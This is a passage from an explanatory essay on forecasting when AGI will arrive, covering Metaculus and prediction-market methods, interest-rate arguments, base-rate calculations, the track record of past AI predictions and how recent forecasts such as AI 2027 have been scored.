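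In LEAP, by contrast, the superforecasters' date is three years earlier than the experts'. We can't conclude that superforecasters moved their forecast from 2060 to 2047, because the two studies had different members and defined the milestone differently. The change in which group gives the earlier date is more informative, since both groups within each study answered the same question, but the two studies also recruited different kinds of experts. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most, so superforecasters may also have had larger errors to correct.

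The tournament's superforecasters gave very different odds when the definition changed. In a survey afterwards, 78 of them gave a median chance of only 13% that AGI would exist by 2070, although their median date for advanced AI was 2060. The survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or that transformed the world about as much. The survey did not reward accuracy, but the gap is probably mostly due to the harder milestone. A third question asked for the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

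In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with excellent records whose leaders include Lifland, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. That is far above the earlier forecast of 1%, although Samotsvety's definition of AGI only required passing a hard Turing test, and ChatGPT had come out between the two forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Samotsvety's members were also unusually interested in AI. Forecasters with good records on short-run questions can therefore hold almost any view of AGI by 2030.

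The same problem now arises with AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. It is still unclear how far that skill extends to less ordinary questions.

### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and build up a record of accuracy. For a question about a date, each forecaster enters a probability curve over possible dates. Metaculus averages these curves into a headline date much as AI Impacts does, but it counts only each person's latest forecast and gives recent forecasts more weight. Its long-standing formula numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts carry half the total weight. The headline date can therefore change within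 days of news, but it may mostly reflect the few dozen people who reacted to that news.

Metaculus' two main AGI questions are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In each, a single system has to pass four tests.

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind held for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
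| Score 90% on sentences whose ambiguous pronouns take common sense to interpret | Average 90% on exam questions from many subjects |
| Match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions |

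Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the criteria for general AI as they stood in March 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, they are too strict in requiring an AI to assemble a model car. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so this requirement could delay the date the criteria are met well past the point at which AI can do most remote work. 80,000 Hours also considers the criteria too lax, because none of the four tests requires an AI to carry out long projects or have new ideas. A system could therefore pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

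The median forecast for the weaker question was once October 2025. In July 2025 it was May 2027, and by the second half of 2026 it had slipped to September 2027. AI can already do much harder mathematics than the SAT requires, so the question may remain open partly because nobody has given one system all four tests.

The median for general AI has moved a long way in both directions.

| Forecast made | Median date for general AI |
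|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away |
| October 2022 | 2040 |
| December 2024 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 |

The current estimate on Metaculus is 15 April 2030, only 11 days later than in February 2025. In between, the median moved almost three years later and then back. Lifland's and Greenblatt's forecasts also moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. The similarity only weakly supports their reasoning, because Metaculus forecasters read the same news and often the same authors. The question's page lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the key factors.

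The Metaculus forecast also covers a wide range of dates. When its median was November 2030, it showed a 25% chance of general AI by March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would come after October 2036.

Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI. In the second half of 2026 the median was 28 months, a little longer than a fast takeoff as defined here, and the middle half of the probability ran from 8 months to almost 10 years. Counting 28 months from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI at the time. This estimate is rough, and only 357 people had answered the question about the gap. But superintelligence could come before general AI as Metaculus defines it, because a superintelligence without a robot couldn't assemble the model car.

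### Betting on AGI

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 40 cents, this is usually taken to mean that traders see about a 40% chance of the event. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market, copies the Metaculus question and its criteria. In April 2026 its expected year was 2036, compared with a Metaculus median of September 2032 a month earlier. Much of that difference may come from Manifold showing a mean instead of a median. The market was also very thin, so a few traders could have moved the expected year by several years.

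Manifold's *AGI When?* has a simpler target, the year in which an AI passes a high-quality adversarial Turing test. A commenter once noted that it and Metaculus both forecast 2030, despite their different definitions. Another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76%, but it had seven traders, and its outcome depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

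Real-money exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket have offered contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by a given date. Risking money gives traders more reason to be careful, but they are betting on a company's announcement rather than on AGI itself.

Prices for distant events are poor evidence even when traders are well informed, because a bet ties up money for years. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, nine years from now, and every trader thinks the chance is 60%. If savings earn 4% a year, the most they should pay for the contract is

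$0.60 ÷ 1.04⁹ = $0.42

The opposite contract, which pays $1 if AGI doesn't arrive, is worth $0.40 ÷ 1.04⁹ = $0.28 to them. They would buy it only when the first contract costs more than 72 cents, since the two prices add up to a dollar. Between 42 and 72 cents, none of these traders has a reason to trade, although they all agree on 60%. Exchanges can narrow this range by paying interest on the money traders have invested. Traders can also sell early, as a commenter on the *AGI When?* market suggested to someone who had bet everything on AGI coming after 2025. But a trader who plans to sell next year is mainly betting on what other people will think then.

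Prediction markets also need someone to judge the outcome. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29% in March 2025, and would resolve to yes if "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One user refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. Alexander complains more generally that the resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus keep letting forecasters down. A market's price combines the chance of AGI with the chance that the judges will recognise it, so it doesn't show either one separately.

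Winnings may also be worthless in some of the outcomes that matter most. If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect, and if it makes everyone rich, an extra thousand dollars hardly matters. Suppose traders give AGI a 60% chance but expect money to be useless in a third of the cases where it arrives. A bet on AGI then wins useful money in 40% of cases, the same as a bet against it, so the price settles near 50 cents instead of 60.

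Markets have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, with forecasts covering periods from hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. This is useful evidence about the reliability of forecasts for next year's elections, but Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting still lacks the resolved cases needed for such a check.

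### What interest rates imply

A much larger market might contain a forecast of AGI without anyone having asked for one. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected AGI soon, long-term interest rates would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to pay more. In the standard economic model,

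real interest rate = ρ + θ × g

where ρ is how impatient people are, g is how fast their consumption will grow, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and g is 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone knew that AGI would raise growth to 10% five years from now, the rate on a 30-year bond would be almost 10%.

Long-term real interest rates were below 2% at the time, so the three concluded that markets did not expect AGI to transform the economy within 30 years. This evidence is attractive because investors have enormous sums at stake and don't need to agree on a definition of AGI.

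Uncertainty weakens the signal. Suppose investors see a 50% chance of the boom in the example. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years would be worth 41 cents without the boom and 5.5 cents with it, so it sells for the average, about 23 cents. That price implies a rate of 4.9%, well below the midpoint between 3% and 10%. The no-boom outcome affects the price more because investors expect to need the money more in that case. An even chance of AGI would raise the rate by about two percentage points, and a smaller chance would raise it by less. Government borrowing or heavy spending on data centres could move rates by similar amounts.

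Critics also doubt that bond prices would reflect investors' expectations about AGI. A trader who expects AGI in 2031 can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet may lose money for years unless other investors come to agree, and most may never have considered when AGI might arrive. AGI also might not make the typical saver richer. If people expect its profits to go to a few owners of companies and computing power, those who fear for their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down.

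## How past AI predictions turned out

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and all the dates that have passed were wrong. It is too early to check forecasts of AGI in 2031.

### The founders' predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk written with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines that Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes their claim that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. They gave no year for that, but they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, about 30 years later than they predicted.

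Simon's most famous prediction is that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Lists of failed predictions often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many old forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and found the passage around it more cautious. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, unfamiliar problems or face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting anything as general as HLMI. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines can do all of them, so this caveat doesn't narrow Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do. That claim was wrong by either of the deadlines the two dates imply, 1980 and 1985.

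In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. People hold this prediction against him more often than any other, but he may never have made it. He denied it at the time and later called the quotation "made up". The journalist, Brad Darrach, made other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and writing that the robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months when it could barely get along a straight corridor. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) still lists the quotation among Minsky's failed predictions. But Minsky was also optimistic in his own writing. In 1967 he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation.

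I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, pushed back his predicted date. In 1962 he guessed 1978, but by 1970 he had changed this to 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated computing power instead of relying on their impressions. Moravec's hardware projection was about right, according to the Archive, but computers didn't have humanlike abilities by 2010. He wrongly assumed that the abilities would come with the power, and forecasters who extrapolate effective compute today could make the same mistake.

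The Archive also counts Kurzweil as wrong because computers did not routinely pass the Turing test by 2019. This seems to conflict with Kurzweil's own description of his forecast. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, quote him as saying that one of his "key (and consistent)" predictions was that a computer would pass by 2029, which is still three years away. His shorter-range predictions have done badly. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu recalls reviewing many futurists in 2022, including Kurzweil, and finding their predictions and reasoning generally wrong.

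A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. It gives a better idea of what researchers believed than famous quotations, which people remember for being wrong.

| Answer in 1972 | Share | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | none |

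More than half of the respondents were too optimistic. But the most common answer was the most distant option, which could still be right.

### A collection of 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala examined whether past predictions about AI had anything in common, using a database of 257 made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the person had given a range. He left the date unchanged if the prediction was for a slightly weaker or stronger kind of AI.

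About a third of the predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing (34% of the 62 labelled as expert predictions and 39% of the other 33). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Experts often disagreed by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

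The clustering of predictions around 20 years away matters because someone who said "in about 20 years" in 1960 and someone who said it in 2010 can't both have been responding to the evidence. Twenty years is also a convenient answer, because it is soon enough to make the work seem important but too distant for anyone to check during the predictor's career.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with others was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the person's background.

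| Background | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Background makes a large difference to forecasts, although Armstrong warned that the data was very sparse. People who had chosen to work on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, but this doesn't show which group was right.

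AI Impacts tried to estimate the effect of such selection in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015). It guessed that dates people volunteer in public are less than a decade earlier than those they would give in a survey, and that groups selected for optimism give dates around two decades earlier than others. The collection is narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one version of it came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews.

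The people who forecast AGI near 2031 are also a small group who volunteer their dates and read each other's work. AI Impacts estimated the bias when typical forecasts were several decades away, and it is unlikely to stay the same size as AGI gets closer. If it did, adding two decades to 2031 would give 2051, not far from the date LEAP's experts chose. The recent forecasts may still be wrong, but a prediction of AGI in five years doesn't fit the old habit of predicting it in 20.

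A follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Errors, Insights, and Lessons of Famous Artificial Intelligence Predictions*, examined five well-known cases in detail. It again found that experts were overconfident, and concluded that models do better than expert judgement. This gives some support for building models like the AI Futures Project's, though many of that model's inputs are also expert guesses.

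### Turning 70 years of failure into a probability

A forecaster can also use the record without asking why anyone was wrong. AGI has never happened, so its base rate is zero, but a rule that gave zero to everything new would rule out every invention. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this. If something has succeeded s times in n attempts, and we know nothing else about it, his rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at

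(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Researchers held the workshop that gave AI its name in 1956. If each year since then counts as one failed attempt, there have been 70. The chance for the next year is 1/72. If that year fails too, the chance for the year after is 1/73, and so on. The chance that all of the next five years fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × 74/75 × 75/76 = 71/76

That leaves a 5/76 chance of AGI by 2031, or about 7%.

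However, the rule gives an oddly high 1/2 chance of success before any attempts have been made, so in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 98% chance within 50 years. Davidson raised this problem in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and used a much lower starting chance, with 1/300 as his central value. After 70 years without success, this gives a chance of 1/370 for the next year and 5/374, or a little over 1%, for the next five years.

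Davidson also questioned whether attempts should be counted in years. Very few people worked on AI in 1960, and their computers were extremely weak, so a year of failure then should perhaps count for less than a year of failure now. He therefore also counted attempts by research effort and computing power.

Suppose the largest training runs use 10^21 times as much computation as the first AI programs did, and their computation keeps growing fourfold a year, or about 1,000-fold in five years. Suppose also that the total AI research ever done has doubled 17 times, from 10 person-years to 1.3 million. The table applies Laplace's original rule to each way of counting to show how much the choice matters.

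| One attempt is | Failed so far | Next five years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70 | 5 | 5/76 = 7% |
| A tenfold increase in training computation | 21 | 3 | 3/25 = 12% |
| A doubling of all research so far, by people only | 17 | 1 | 1/19 = 5% |
| The same, with AI doing most new research | 17 | 5 | 5/23 = 22% |

Counting by computing power gives a higher figure than counting by years because computing power is growing about twice as fast now as it has on average since 1956. The last row has the highest figure, but its reasoning is rather circular because it assumes that AI will soon do most AI research. Davidson weighed several ways of counting and arrived at a central estimate of about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

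None of these figures is based on what we know about present AI systems, so they are only starting points for a forecast like Alexander's. He gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034, and interpolating between the two gives roughly 40% by the end of 2031. Going from 7% to 40% means raising the odds from 5:71 to 2:3, which requires evidence that is about nine times as likely if AGI is coming by 2031 as if it isn't. Starting from Davidson's 1%, the evidence would have to be about 50 times as likely, and starting from 22%, only 2.4 times. People with different starting points can therefore agree about everything that has happened since 2020 and still disagree about 2031.

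### Whether the old failures still count

Some of AI's founders were optimistic because they thought chess came close to the core of intelligence. They believed a machine that mastered it would have captured something general that they could apply elsewhere. Deep Blue mastered chess but could do nothing else. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 article in *Fortune* that called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", in which people get a simple program to work and take this as a sign that real intelligence is within reach.

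Forecasters who now extrapolate from software and mathematics are open to the same criticism, because they expect skill at tasks with checkable answers to spread to management, research and running a shop. Their extrapolation is smaller than the founders' was, since a single model can already write code, translate and discuss tax law, but nobody knows how far the skill will spread.

The record also shouldn't be given too much weight, because until AGI arrives, only the predictions that were too early can be checked. If 100 people had each picked a different year from 1970 to 2069, 57 of them would have been wrong by the end of 2026 and none right. If AGI then arrived in 2031, 38 of the 100 would have predicted it too late, but a list of failed predictions compiled in 2026 would include none of them.

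According to Muehlhauser, hopes for human-level AI were highest from 1956 to 1973, and few experts afterwards discussed it as something they might see soon, so the field has not constantly promised it within 20 years. The 1980s boom was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's rules for one narrow job. The database contained only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec.

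Some people saw the problem in time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods researchers were using, and Muehlhauser thinks his critique was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single part has an easily described job. Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well. Shannon also warned in 1963 that prophecies tend to be "far too conservative", because people extrapolate in a straight line while technology grows exponentially.

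The early optimists failed because their methods had faults that a careful critic could identify, and a critic of today's forecasts should be able to do the same. Alexander's worry that AI may need to learn on the job is one such objection, as is Greenblatt's finding that his agents were bad at choosing research ideas. The failures of the 1960s are a good reason to keep a wide range of dates for now, but they will be little reason to doubt a forecast if AI overcomes those weaknesses.

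### Forecasts for 2025

Since about 2020, people have made many forecasts with time horizons short enough to score, and early results were mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers dated 32 specific milestones, and judged the dates "just right" overall. Piper and a co-author found that language models then surprised nearly everyone in 2022 and 2023, including machine-learning researchers and superforecasters. Open Philanthropy's July 2023 analysis of a Metaculus tournament with prize money found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, the economic indicators.

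The best-documented recent test of AI predictions is a survey that AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, which 421 people answered. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than typical researchers do. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project scored the answers together.

| At the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
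|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
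| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, with security the main exception. They had some help on FrontierMath because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to 24%. That score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement.

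Forecasts of revenue were the furthest off. The starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents assumed it would grow two- or threefold, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting figure.

### Todd's scores

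Benjamin Todd joined LEAP, the monthly forecasting panel, in August 2025, and the October 2026 review compares Todd's forecasts with those of the other members. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most of the panel. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters or the public. AI reached 53% a year before that date. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

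Todd's explanation is that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many forecasts, including Todd's, fell between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so AI may be only a few years from solving a test on which it scores almost nothing.

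The AI Digest respondents forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath a full year before the date Todd gave for 32%. Their forecast was more accurate, as were their expectations of short-run progress in general. They were wrong about public opinion, partly because some of them expected AI to have visibly affected jobs by then. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output.

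### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* contains many numbers that its authors could later check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates, for each number, how fast reality moved relative to the scenario. A pace of 50% means that a change that takes six months in the scenario took a year in reality.

In February they put the overall pace at about 65%. By July more data had raised it to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%. The individual results varied widely:

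- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had scores going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. In September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, when the scenario had only $38 billion for the largest company.
- A company worth $500 billion appeared about four months late.
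- METR's 80% time horizon moved at 104% of the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace of a graph the group had published with an error in it.
- AI sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the group now thinks it had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the lower figures were more meaningful. They were grading their own work, but they published a spreadsheet with every prediction and result.

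At 65% of the scenario's pace, its takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of all happening in 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff would shift that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This calculation goes well beyond what they had tested. Nearly all of the predictions they graded concern 2025, when AI in the scenario improves steadily and companies earn more from it. Someone who expected no intelligence explosion could have predicted much the same for that year. The scenario becomes distinctive in 2027, when AI takes over AI research, and grading the 2025 predictions can't show whether that part is right.

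### Mathematics

The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics, where the predicted dates were too late. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, or something similar, was about 2054. If the typical respondent thought the chance was the same every year, they would have given it only about a 4% chance of happening by September 2026, when OpenAI published its solution to the Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow.

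People who followed AI closely did little better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, from 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, having assumed that producing new insights would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict rapid progress, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

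In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used an example from mathematics to explain why it is hard to predict when AI will arrive. They distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a lot of work of a known kind, from progress by insight. People can predict grind fairly well, as project managers do. Their example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, because nobody could sensibly estimate when it would come. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The community that maintains Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day.

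They were right that nobody could predict when it would happen. But the example suggests that a large amount of AI labour can solve some problems that seemed to need insight by laborious work instead, at least where a computer can check each step. If the remaining obstacles to AGI are like that, they may be overcome just as suddenly. The record in mathematics is a poor guide, though, if progress on them depends on slow experiments or on judgements that nobody can check quickly.

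Even a miss this large is only limited evidence against the forecasters, because events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14 and Todd's other forecasts were much closer. The survey median is harder to excuse, since it was off by decades and combined the answers of more than a thousand researchers.

### Predictions that came too early

Company heads have often predicted AI advances that did not arrive on time. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this had not come true, even on the charitable reading that he meant only Anthropic's code. *2025 in AI predictions* also marks the prediction false, and rejects the number of lines of code as a relevant measure. It marks Marcus correct for predicting that no single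 system would complete more than four tasks on a list of hard ones by the end of 2025.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August. One came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them.
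- Amodei made the forecast about code.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The Ledger's success rate of one in five is compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because the Ledger scores whether an event happened by its deadline and Todd measures how late it was. A forecast that comes true six months late fails by the first standard but is fairly good by the second. The Ledger also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are presumably bolder than most. By October 2026, a year after Amodei's deadline, AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, although "most" may still be less than 90%.

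Predictions about whole professions have done worse than predictions about what AI can do. Hinton's forecast covered both AI's ability to read scans and whether hospitals would still need radiologists. The United States now has more radiologists than in 2016. In 2012 the investor Vinod Khosla expected technology to replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade. Both men seem to have assumed that once AI could do a central part of a job, the job would soon disappear.

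Anthropic predicts "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which is only a few months away. Redwood Research notes that the company often describes this level as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". An AI that can prove famous theorems partly meets Anthropic's definition, which also covers fields such as biology and engineering.

Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu points out that Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025.

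### From benchmark scores to a date for AGI

In the AI Digest results, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were not more accurate. Those who expected it later did very slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. The results therefore don't quite support the obvious conclusion from Todd's review, that people who expected slow progress were wrong and AGI must be closer than they think.

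Epoch AI explains how someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI to arrive late. Lifland and Erdil disagree by many years about when AGI will arrive, mainly because Erdil thinks benchmark scores are weaker evidence of how close it is. RE-Bench was designed to measure AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. An AI could therefore get a perfect score and still be unable to replace the people who wrote the test.

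A small calculation shows how little a shared prediction can settle. Suppose someone is undecided between AGI in 2031 and AGI in 2045. People who expect the early date had given a 60% chance to benchmark scores like those of 2025, and people who expect the late date had given 50%. After seeing the scores, the undecided person should give the early date a probability of

60 ÷ (60 + 50) = 55%

If the second group had given only 10%, the answer would be 86%. METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is closer to this second case, because many people who predicted late dates for AGI had doubted that AI would help so much so soon.

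The forecasting successes of the past 18 months are also not independent. Reasoning models raised scores on mathematics, programming and security at about the same time, so anyone who expected them to keep improving would have got many questions right for the same reason. Counting each benchmark as a separate success makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Revenue is perhaps a better sign of progress than any benchmark, since customers pay for work they find useful. AI revenue grew faster than even the bullish AI Digest respondents expected, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is only getting better at tests. But a company can earn a great deal from an assistant that still needs human supervision.

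Shifts in other forecasters' views are also a weak test of a long-range forecast, because they can reverse. In April 2025, the forecasting company FutureSearch had later dates than the *AI 2027* group. When other forecasters moved towards FutureSearch's dates later that year, its Dan Schwarz saw light evidence in the company's favour, but many of them moved back in 2026. Waiting for the outcome is slow, and older forecasts are often no help in the meantime. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that forecasts made ten or more years ahead are often too vague to judge.

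*AI 2027* will provide a more informative test fairly soon. It forecasts that coding will be automated at the start of 2027. If events continue at 70–90% of its pace, that should happen between about March and October of that year, and superintelligence should arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029. People who expect AGI in the 2040s would not predict either event by those dates.

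## Why individual forecasts and surveys give different dates

The forecasts near 2031 and the survey dates are often decades apart. The table lists the main forecasts and survey results by their 50% dates. Two rows come from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues wrote up in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Who | When asked | Event | Condition | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
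| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | TED-AI | Unclear whether slowdowns count | mid-2029 |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a robotics test | – | April 2030 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | AI R&D parity | – | early 2031 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | TED-AI | Unclear whether slowdowns count | mid-2033 |
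| Alexander | June 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No international pause or catastrophe | 2034 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | TED-AI | – | late 2034 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | – | 2038 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | – | 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
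| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | FAOL | – | 2116 |

Alexander's 2031 is left out of this comparison because it is his modal date, the year he considers most likely. Comparing it with a survey's 50% date would add three years to the gap that don't reflect any real disagreement.

### Definitions

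In the 2023 survey, the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) were 69 years apart, although both milestones describe machines that can do all human work. The gap between Alexander's date and LEAP's is far smaller, so different definitions could in principle explain all of it.

A better test is to compare forecasts that people made at about the same time for similar events. The Forecasting Research Institute finished collecting LEAP's answers in May 2026, and Alexander posted his dates on Astral Codex Ten in June. His 50% date was 2034, 16 years before the experts' date of 2050.

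The two dates depend on different conditions. LEAP's date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, and without that assumption it becomes about 2057. Alexander's date leaves out futures with an international pause or a catastrophe. If there is a 20% chance that one of these prevents AGI for decades, his overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when his conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in about 2040. The adjusted dates are 17 years apart, so the conditions make little difference to the gap.

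LEAP's event is also harder than Alexander's in three ways:

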